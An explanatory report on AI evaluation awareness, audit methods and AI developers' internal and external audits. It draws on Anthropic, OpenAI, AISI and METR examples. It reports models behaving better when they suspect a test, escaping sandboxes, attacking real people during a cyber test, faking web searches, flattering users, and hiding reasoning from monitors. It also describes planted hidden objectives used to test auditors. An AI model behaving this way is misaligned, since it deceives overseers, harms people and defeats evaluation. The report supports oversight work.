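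In November 2026, Anthropic similarly found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. The company said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

A model that recognises a test doesn't always mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned this in 11% of interactions. Testers who only count a model's remarks about being tested could therefore wrongly conclude that awareness had fallen.

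The 96% figure alone doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. Testers also need to know how often it suspects a test in real conversations, because if that rate were also 96%, the model would have no way of behaving differently in the two. Anthropic reports that internal activity in another model, Claude Sonnet 5, appears to distinguish evaluations from real usage to a large extent.

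### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. To find out whether suspecting a test affects what the model does, researchers have to vary how strongly it suspects one while keeping the task the same.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited the reasoning that OpenAI models write before they act and measured how often the models then broke rules covertly. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, a digest of research papers, gives the results.

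*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a simpler test of two Claude models. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. Half of the comparison added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Models | What the researchers changed | Misbehaviour without the sign of a test | Misbehaviour with it |
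|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Removed remarks about being tested | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| OpenAI models | Added remarks about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Added a line to the prompt | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Added a line to the prompt | 34% | 7% |

In every row, the models misbehaved less when there was a sign of a test, but the difference ranges from 4 to 27 percentage points. The last row is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

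In the OpenAI experiment, o4-mini mentioned being tested in 5.5% of cases after training against covert rule-breaking, up from 0.9% before, and o3 did so in 4.5%, up from 2.3%. Some of the improvement in their behaviour may therefore have come from the models becoming better at noticing tests.

peralice's result is more tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice softened the post's original title after a reader's comment. The extra line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. A control line that mentioned good behaviour but not a test would help to separate the two explanations. There is some supporting evidence, though. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of tasks, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet it also cheated on a coding task from another benchmark, and peralice's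 impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

Anthropic has tried to measure the same thing using the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read this activity to review each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

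Taken literally, awareness of being tested affected what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audits. But cheema complains that Anthropic's wording is confusing and that the company says almost nothing about whether the model's choices became better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might only ask one more question. The complaint is fair, because readers can't use the 43% to correct Anthropic's other results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

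Anthropic has described the effects as modest in at least one case, Sonnet 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether some models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. A later result raises the same question. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Training could account for the whole fall, but the two percentages can't show whether it did.

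### Bad behaviour in a test still counts

An incident in July 2026 gives developers good reason not to dismiss a failure just because the model thought nothing was real. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation.

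Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

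So evaluation awareness weakens good results far more than bad ones. If the résumé assistant treats an applicant unfairly in a test, the company has found a problem, but fair treatment in a test is weaker evidence that the assistant will treat real applicants fairly.

### Making tests look like real use

Testers can begin by removing obvious signs that a model is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. Suspiciously convenient opportunities to cheat and invented people with stock names are harder to disguise.

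A more thorough remedy is to build the test from real past conversations, a method OpenAI described in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Researchers take old conversations, remove identifying details, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. Because the user's messages are real, the model has few clues that it is being tested. With this method, OpenAI caught GPT-5.1 using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, a failure that testers would have been unlikely to think of.

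Old conversations contain only what people have already asked, so they are poor material for studying new uses or rare dangers. They also work less well for testing agents. If the new model opens a file that the old model didn't, the record may not include that file's contents, and testers have to simulate the rest of the session.

Simulations can be convincing. When researchers asked four models from 2025, including GPT-5, to tell simulated coding sessions from real ones, all four did little better than chance. Newer models may be better at this, given how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test, so testers need to repeat the check with each new model.

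The résumé company could test for flaw (f) more easily by submitting 400 invented applications through its public website, mixed in with real ones, and uploading the same 400 from the account its testers normally use. If the assistant's scores for the two sets differ by more than the usual variation between readings, the company has found the flaw without having to understand the model's internals. It would first have to repair its logs to recover the scores, and warn someone in the personnel department so that recruiters don't invite the invented applicants to interviews.

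### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for awareness of being tested. They compare its activity on obvious tests and on ordinary requests to find patterns that distinguish the two. They can then check whether those patterns appear in other tests, or suppress them and rerun the tests.

In about 29% of Anthropic's main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the model's internal activity showed signs of awareness of being tested that its written reasoning did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those signs, the model behaved somewhat worse. This is direct evidence that awareness had improved its results, but it is incomplete because the model might also recognise tests in ways the researchers had not identified and so could not suppress.

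Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI. Their paper, *Loss of Oversight*, concludes that simple methods of this kind are beginning to reach everyday use, but the more advanced ones are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. It also concludes that models which adjust their behaviour to tests already threaten the validity of some audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

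Reading the model's written reasoning takes fewer resources, but it is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored.

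Lack of access is another obstacle. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to see inside models to counter awareness that the models don't express, and that without this access governments may soon be unable to verify strong safety claims. The résumé company also lacks this access, so it couldn't check any results its supplier gave it.

### Planting flaws to test the auditors

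Nobody knows how many flaws an audit of a real system has missed, so researchers can instead plant a flaw in a system and check whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, gave a model the aim of pleasing reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of those errors. The model also exploited the rest, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it not to reveal the aim when asked.

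Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the aim. Between them, they searched the training data, attacked the model with unusual prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not discover the aim.

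Four teams are too few to show exactly how much access helps. The planted aim was also unusually easy to find in the training data, because the researchers had put written descriptions of it there. A company whose assistant had learned a bad habit by accident would have no such documents to search. Still, the successful teams used several methods, and they could use what they found with one to decide where to look with another.

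A larger benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), suggests a more complicated answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, which the models don't reveal when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools, and the researchers compared how often it identified the hidden behaviour with each set.

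The agent did best with tools that had another model write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for reading the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't improve the agent's results, so an organisation can't judge a combination of tools by testing each one separately. The agent also found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them using documents rather than examples of the behaviour. This supports the suspicion that the three successful teams in 2025 had a relatively easy target.

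The two studies' findings on access are compatible, because one tested human teams on a single model and the other tested an AI agent on many models. Together they give a company reason to start with varied prompts, which need no special access, and to seek deeper access when the stakes are high.

The résumé company could run a small version of the same experiment. An engineer could plant ten flaws in a copy of the assistant, including a cut-off that rejects anyone with a foreign postcode and a policy document with an expired date. The red team, the stress testers, the scenario group and the compliance auditors would search for them independently. If the red team and the stress testers each missed three flaws, the company would check whether they missed the same three. Ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate. The engineer will also tend to plant the kinds of flaw that engineers think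 of, so someone from outside the team should choose half of them.

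## Can a company audit itself and act on what it finds?

A company's own auditors can find problems that outsiders would miss, because they can see its records and unreleased models. It is harder for the company to show that its auditors judged it honestly, or to make sure managers act on bad news. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers had felt something was wrong.

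### Access and independence

Anthropic found cybersecurity tests that had reached the open internet by searching its own transcripts, which no outsider could have searched without its help. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company halted all such tests on the day it identified the suspicious transcripts. But Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

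Insiders also depend on their employer for pay and promotion, and they may have to judge a friend's work or their own. At the résumé company, the engineer who wrote the file converter would know best where to look for hidden text (a), but would also have the most reason to call it a minor problem. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors from a technical team may lose their independence if they audit controls they recently helped design, unless they first have a cooling-off period.

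Outsiders are more independent but see less, and they can have their own conflicts of interest, for example if their firm hopes to sell consulting services to the company.

### A design for the audit function

Gomez and colleagues set out the main choices for AI developers in a December 2025 design proposal. They reasoned from professional standards and practice in other industries and did not test any of the options, so the ratings below are their judgements. The example questions apply their scheme to the résumé company.

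| What the auditors examine | Example question | How fast the assurance goes stale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does it obey hidden instructions? | Fast | High |
| The surrounding system | Do the logs record every score and who asked for it? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who can withdraw the assistant, and does the board hear about problems? | Slowly | Low |

Assurance about a model goes out of date fastest because a test covers only one version of the model and the attacks known at the time. Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, and better prompting can bring out abilities that earlier testers missed. Developers also keep replacing their models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, or about three between yearly audits. Assurance about logging and access controls lasts longer because these usually change only when engineers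 decide to change them.

Their argument about models is convincing, but governance may change faster than they expect. Five versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the last one changed who may read the company's full risk reports. An auditor who checked that rule in June would have had to check it again in July.

The company must also decide who does the auditing. Employees know its systems and can keep sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and needs access to its secrets. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018, then moved to a mix of outside and in-house auditing, and did most of the work in-house by 2024.

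Gomez and colleagues prefer that AI developers employ a head of internal audit who brings in specialists as needed. The head can keep the most sensitive material from the specialists, though this weakens the evidence behind their conclusions. When the outside evaluator METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence.

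Yearly audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries, and Gomez and colleagues think they suit governance. They suggest quarterly audits for fast-changing risks or after a serious incident, and a quick review of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software can check some controls continuously. The résumé company could run a program every night to confirm that each of the day's scores has a log entry, although someone would have to check the program. More frequent audits take more of the engineers' time, including time they would otherwise spend on safety.

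Finally, the auditors need information, which Gomez and colleagues divide into four grades.

| Grade | What it includes | What the résumé company's auditors could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Whether anyone is responsible for the yearly bias audit |
| Procedural | Instructions, system documentation, test methods | How the engineers are supposed to keep logs |
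| Operational | Interviews, demonstrations of daily work, incident records | That managers use scores to choose whom to dismiss (c) |
| Technical | Logs, code, the model itself | That hidden text raises scores (a) |

Auditors who see only the first two grades can assess how a control should work, but not whether it works that way. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing had written procedures, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

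Technical information is the most dangerous to share, because someone who stole a powerful model could cause great harm with it. Companies can reduce the danger by limiting access instead of refusing it. For example, OpenAI let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. If a company won't allow even that, its auditors should say that they can give only limited assurance.

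### Which developers have one?

In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers covered governance or compliance with the developers' own safety policies. Developers mostly commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certificates.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much this changed in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a regular "internal review" of how it carries out the policy. It doesn't specify who will conduct the review or whether they will report to the board, so the review may not be an internal audit in Schuett's sense.

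Anthropic has also filed a prospectus (the document a company issues before selling shares to the public), which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Listed companies normally have internal auditors, but these could work only on the accounts and never examine a model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, got through the company's checks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

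The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers using several "reward signals" and makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made things worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

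Before the release, OpenAI got these results:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions | Generally good, including on behaviour | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model | Users may like a model that flatters them |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |

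OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but those that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Here the users had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. OpenAI's specification for its models' behaviour also explicitly discourages sycophancy. A compliance auditor who checked which release test covered each rule in the specification could have found the gap before the update existed.

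The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model partly to earn them. A model that had learned to get good ratings through flattery would probably get them in the trial too.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' subjective impressions, even though the evaluations and the user trial were positive. It released the update, mainly because the trial users had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that releasing the update had been "the wrong call".

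### Failing to look and failing to act

OpenAI released the update without testing it for sycophancy, and went ahead despite a warning from its testers. Better tests can correct the first mistake, but correcting the second depends on who can stop a release and what evidence they need.

OpenAI announced changes to address both. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised broader offline evaluations and planned an extra trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

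OpenAI's failure to act on its testers' concerns is easier to excuse than its failure to look for the problem. The testers hadn't identified what was wrong. Experienced testers may find something slightly odd about many updates, and a company that cancelled all of these would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them. The new rule would allow this, although OpenAI doesn't specify how serious a doubt has to be or who decides if testers and managers disagree. OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but outsiders can't check what the testers said or how firmly they said it.

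An internal audit function would probably have helped more with finding problems than with acting on them. Auditors who report to the board don't approve each release, but they could have pointed out months earlier that staff were worried about a risk that no release test covered.

The résumé company could also fail to act on what its audit finds. Suppose its auditors discover, halfway through a round of redundancies, that managers are using the assistant's scores to choose whom to dismiss (c). The personnel director agrees to stop the practice once the round is over. The audit has found the problem, but the employees with outdated résumés still lose their jobs. The board could prevent this by deciding in advance which findings require an immediate halt, and by asking for a list of overdue fixes at every meeting.

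### Is self-audit just for show?

Critics object that a company can appoint auditors, publish reassuring reports and carry on as before. Regulators and customers may then trust it more than they would have without the audit. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" under its safety policy, because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. They still came to view the policy fairly positively, partly because its reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

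One proposal is that auditors should report to the board, so that executives can't filter out bad news. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice requires a company to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages systemic risks, but lets the company choose who does this and how. This gets information to the directors, but they may lack the expertise to question it, and they have commercial reasons to approve a release.

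The board may also learn of a decision only after it is made. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The assessment needs both bodies' approval only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks from other companies' models.

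Another safeguard is to let employees report problems without going through their managers. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect employees who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

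Employees can report only what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read the full risk reports. The company now guarantees full access to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because it wants to protect very sensitive information as the company grows. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means fewer people can notice a misleading claim.

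A channel for reporting breaches would also have been of little use to OpenAI's testers, because a model that feels slightly off doesn't clearly break a rule. In 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations. This may encourage people who are unsure to speak up, but it too concerns breaches of the policy.

### Outside reviews of compliance

A company can also pay outsiders to check whether it follows its own safety policy. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue that such reviews would probably improve compliance, citing research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers, although others may censor themselves. But reviewers can leak or misuse the company's secrets. One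 study Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

They describe three versions of such a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, and staff interviews | All four grades |
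| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of failing | No delays | The company delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version comes close to what critics fear, because a company could show an accounting firm its policies and organisation charts, announce that a review had taken place and change nothing. The other two versions are harder to use this way, because the public learns the result and a failure delays the company's plans.

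Even a thorough compliance review can approve a bad decision, because a company can follow an inadequate policy. OpenAI says the GPT-4o update went through the normal checks, so a reviewer who asked only whether staff followed the process might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic has committed to an outside compliance review about once a year, but that review will also examine procedures and "not substantive outcomes". Reviewers have to assess the company's reasoning about risk to judge the outcomes.

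### How Anthropic arranges external review

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has a separate process for outsiders to review its reasoning. The rules changed during 2026, and on 2 December Anthropic listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as its current policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February, required an external review only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and the public version left out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Under the current definition, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to plausibly double the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

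Since version 3.2, from April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. The policy gives no such right to employees, customers or governments. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part has at least one reviewer.

Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's conduct.

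The main weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because expensive safeguards would follow. A compulsory review creates a similar but milder incentive not to declare a model highly capable.

Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR, which had read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered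 it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document dated the day before the announcement stated that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the policy requires an external review when a *model* crosses the threshold, so it's unclear whether the announcement makes one compulsory for the next report.

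Anthropic has gone further than its policy clearly requires. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as "employee-like" and named SecureBio and Accenture as additional evaluators.

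This arrangement gives outsiders much of the access that insiders have, but the public still sees little of the evidence. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which may be true, but readers can't check it. Readers do have METR's main conclusions unredacted, and METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. The public must therefore trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

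Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them after a critical review. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. A law could stop a company from sending its evaluators away, but it would also have to specify which of their findings can delay a release, and who decides if the company disagrees.
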